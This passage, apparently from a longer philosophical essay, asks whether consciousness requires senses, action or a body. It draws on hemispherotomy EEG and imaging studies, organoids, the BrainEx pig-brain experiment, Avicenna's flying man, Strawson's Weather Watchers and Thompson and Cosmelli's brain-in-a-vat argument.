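In a hemispherotomy, surgeons cut the nerve fibres that connect a diseased hemisphere to the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem, so seizures can no longer spread from it. They leave the disconnected hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply, which keeps it alive. Some surgeons disconnect only part of a hemisphere, and a few connections may survive, such as those that carry smell. Otherwise the disconnected tissue receives no signals from the senses and cannot control any muscles.

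The children are plainly conscious after the operation. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes two boys who could walk, run and draw after losing the use of the right hemisphere. One attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. One hemisphere can therefore support consciousness if it keeps its connections. Evidence from ketamine and Guillain–Barré syndrome suggests that a brain can be conscious with hardly any signals going in or out. Together, these findings make it reasonable to ask whether the disconnected hemisphere might also have experiences, which the child could never report because the speaking hemisphere would have no access to them.

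Brain scans gave this idea some support. Blauwblomme's group found that activity in different regions of the boys' disconnected hemispheres still rose and fell together, as it does in a working brain. A computer program trained to tell minimally conscious patients from vegetative ones rated the disconnected hemispheres as less likely to be minimally conscious than the healthy ones. These ratings are hard to interpret because the program had no category for fully conscious people.

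A larger study, *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, compared 26 people who had had the operation with 24 healthy people. It found that the disconnected hemispheres still had a detectable default-mode network, a set of regions that tends to be active when people daydream or think about themselves. The study treats this network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, so its presence does not establish that a disconnected hemisphere is conscious. The same kind of coordinated activity can persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma.

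### Slow waves in isolated cortex

Electrical recordings suggest the opposite. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared EEGs from ten children before and after surgery. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three. The children were awake during the recordings.

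After the operation, large slow waves appeared over the disconnected cortex, at fewer than two a second. The team also measured how steeply the strength of the activity fell from low to high frequencies, a drop that usually becomes steeper as people lose consciousness. The team compared the results with those of 44 healthy children, awake and asleep. The connected side of the brain matched wakefulness, while the disconnected side matched the deeper stages of dreamless sleep and still did so up to three years after surgery.

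Slow waves count against awareness because they reflect brief periods when large numbers of brain cells all stop firing at once. These interruptions seem to prevent the complex exchanges between brain regions that many researchers think consciousness requires. One survey that Colombo and colleagues cite found that people woken from the deepest stage of sleep reported no experience about 70 per cent of the time. Bayne, Seth and Massimini, who proposed the possibility, also worked with Colombo to produce the best evidence against it.

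The other 30 per cent is one reason for caution. Another is that people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite prominent slow waves. Electrodes on the scalp can also miss a small region that behaves differently from its neighbours. Activity in the diseased hemispheres was somewhat slow even before surgery. Afterwards, the disconnected side had smaller and longer waves than in natural sleep, and lacked the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus helps to produce. Colombo's group concludes that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced, but does not claim to have ruled it out.

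Even if the disconnected hemispheres are unconscious, this is weak evidence that consciousness needs senses or muscles, because the operation also cuts them off from the brainstem and thalamus, which keep the cortex awake. The connected hemisphere was also separated from the other hemisphere, but it kept its connections to the brainstem and thalamus, and its activity did not slow significantly. The disconnected hemispheres therefore probably lack the arousal that these deeper regions provide.

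Bayne and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty. They ask whether the deeper structures are part of the basis of consciousness or only switch it on. If they only switch it on, something else could do so instead, and electrical or chemical stimulation might wake an isolated hemisphere. In principle, researchers could then look for consciousness with the magnetic pulses that Comanducci's team used, though stimulating a brain prone to epilepsy is risky.

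An awakened hemisphere would once have belonged to a child who saw and moved. Cerebral organoids, small structures that scientists grow from stem cells to resemble parts of a developing brain, have no such past. Some produce electrical waves a little like those of premature babies. If one were conscious, its experience could not depend on any history of sensing or acting. But organoids are much simpler than brains, and nobody knows whether a test of consciousness developed on human adults would mean anything for them.

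### The flying man

About a thousand years ago, the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence all at once as an adult, with no past. His eyes are covered, and he floats or falls through air so still that he cannot feel it, with his limbs spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna asks, in the section of *The Healing* on the soul, whether this man would affirm that he exists.

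Avicenna thinks the man would undoubtedly affirm that he himself exists. But the man would not affirm the existence of his arms, his heart or his brain, since he has never perceived them. If he could imagine a hand, he would not take it to be part of himself. Avicenna concludes that the self the man is aware of is distinct from his body.

Avicenna's conclusion does not follow. A child can be certain that there is water in a glass without having heard of hydrogen, but the water still contains hydrogen. In the same way, the flying man could know that he exists without knowing that a brain or a living body is part of what he is. Avicenna can answer this objection if self-awareness reveals what a person essentially is, whereas looking at water does not reveal what water is. But that is a further claim, and anyone who thinks the body is part of the mind will reject it.

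It is also doubtful that the man would sense nothing. Avicenna removes sight and contact, but a real man would still feel his outstretched arms, his breathing and, before long, hunger. Kim is in some ways a better example, because in the dark she cannot feel where she is, yet nothing suggests that she doubts she exists.

The sleepers whom Alcaraz-Sánchez and colleagues interviewed come closest to describing the flying man's state of mind from experience. Eight of the 12 said they had known they were aware, as Avicenna would expect. But one remembered only a tapping or pulsing that had not seemed to be happening to anyone. If that memory is accurate, some experiences may occur without self-awareness.

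Avicenna's man can also still act. He could wave his arms, and affirming his own existence is arguably a mental action. The thought experiment takes away his sensation but not his agency, so it cannot show that a creature unable to act could be conscious.

### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who live rooted to the ground on another planet and take a deep interest in the local weather. They see clouds, feel the sun, have beliefs about what will happen next, and hope for some kinds of weather more than others. But they lack the physiology to behave in any way. They are not even disposed to behave, unlike a person paralysed by a drug, who would get up if it wore off.

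Strawson argued against the view that having a mind consists, at least partly, in being disposed to behave in certain ways. Someone who holds this view will ask how a Weather Watcher can want sunshine if it has no tendency to do anything about it. Strawson thinks a creature can want something without being disposed to act on it. People often want things they cannot influence, such as a dry day for a wedding. A critic can reply that these people would press a button to stop the rain if there were one. The Weather Watchers would not, so it is harder to explain what makes their state a desire rather than something like a pleasant thought about the sun.

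This objection applies more to wanting than to experience. Feeling warm does not seem to involve a tendency to do anything, as the case of the young woman who burned on the beach suggests. But the Weather Watchers also think, and deliberate thinking is a mental action. To have no agency at all, they could have only their experiences of the clouds and the warmth.

### From imagining to possibility

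Most readers can easily follow either story. Whether this shows that such beings could exist depends on what the stories are supposed to refute. If the word "conscious" simply meant "disposed to behave in certain ways", a conscious Weather Watcher should sound as contradictory as a married bachelor. It doesn't, which is good evidence against that account of the word's meaning.

A claim about what a thing is made of can be true even if people can easily imagine it being false. In 1641 the theologian Antoine Arnauld pointed out to Descartes that a person can be sure a triangle has a right angle and still doubt Pythagoras's theorem. That person might think they can imagine a right-angled triangle that breaks the theorem, but no such triangle is possible. Thompson and Cosmelli offer their view as a scientific hypothesis about what consciousness requires, so being able to imagine consciousness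 without those requirements doesn't show that the hypothesis is false.

They go further and say that we do not know what to include when we picture a conscious brain on its own. It might need only the neurons, or also the supporting cells around them, or the immune cells and hormones that affect mood and pain. Since nobody knows which of these consciousness needs, they call the bare possibility of such a brain an "empty scenario". This is a fair reason not to trust the picture, but it also weakens their own position, because nobody who is unsure of the minimum that consciousness requires can be sure that it includes a body.

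### What a vat would have to do

Thompson and Cosmelli ask how an engineer would build a vat for a conscious brain. The brain needs fluid to float in, a way to remove its waste, and a blood supply that increases within moments wherever its cells start working harder. The pump and the supplies of oxygen and sugar have to keep up with activity that the brain generates itself and that nobody outside can predict. The equipment must therefore respond to the brain continuously, much as a body does.

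To give the brain ordinary visual experience, the engineer would also have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's commands to move its eyes. No computer could calculate all this in advance. Thompson and Cosmelli think the best solution, and probably the only one, would be to give the brain real sensors and limbs to control. The vat would then be a body, though perhaps one made of metal and plastic.

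Scientists have already built part of such a vat. Bayne and colleagues describe an experiment in which scientists removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and connected them to BrainEx, a system that supplied oxygen and nutrients in a fluid. It restored circulation in the small vessels and kept many cells working for several hours. The scientists saw no sign of coordinated activity across the brain, but the fluid contained a drug that suppresses such activity. BrainEx did some of a body's work, but it was not an agent because it had no eyes or limbs.

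### Constituent or life support?

Thompson and Cosmelli's argument that a brain in a vat would need sensors and limbs assumes that the brain must function exactly as it would in a body, with normal perception of a normal world. A brain that only dreamed, or hallucinated like a ketamine patient, would need much less. They leave open whether cruder signals could produce some kind of consciousness. Their argument therefore supports the claim that ordinary perception needs something like a sensing, moving body, but not that all experience does.

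The argument that a brain needs life support is much stronger, since a brain without oxygen soon stops working. But a thing can need support that is not part of it. An aquarium has to supply a trout with cool, clean, oxygen-rich water, much as a river does, but that does not make a river part of a trout. Thompson and Cosmelli would answer that brain and body regulate each other, whereas a trout has little effect on a river. In a small tank, though, the trout changes the water it depends on, and the tank is still not part of the trout.

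Replacing a body part is a better test of whether it is a constituent of consciousness or only a cause. Some patients have lived with mechanical hearts, awake and talking, so a biological heart is not a constituent. An enactivist can say that the circulation of blood matters, not the organ that circulates it. Replacement cannot refute this, because any successful replacement also circulates blood. But it does not support the view either, because circulation could be indispensable to consciousness and still be only a cause of it.

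Thompson and Cosmelli, following Hurley, concede that a person's experience might stay the same whenever the state of the brain stays the same, even if no brain could in practice be in that state without a body. This comes close to Block's position. They still claim that explaining experience requires mentioning the body, which may well be true, just as a biologist could not explain much about a trout without mentioning water.

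Block's own example is a brain that forms by chance from drifting particles and is briefly in exactly the same state as someone's living brain. He thinks it would have the same experience. Thompson and Cosmelli doubt that such a brain could hold together long enough to experience anything and see no scientific reason to think it would, but no experiment could settle the disagreement.

Scientists could test whether consciousness can continue without senses or muscles by repeating the BrainEx study at body temperature and without the drug that suppressed brain activity. They could then look for the complex activity that accompanies consciousness in people. Finding it would be strong evidence that consciousness can continue without senses or muscles, but not that it can continue without life support, because a machine would be keeping the brain alive. Bayne and colleagues stress how serious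 the ethical questions would be, since the animal might be conscious and have no way to show it.
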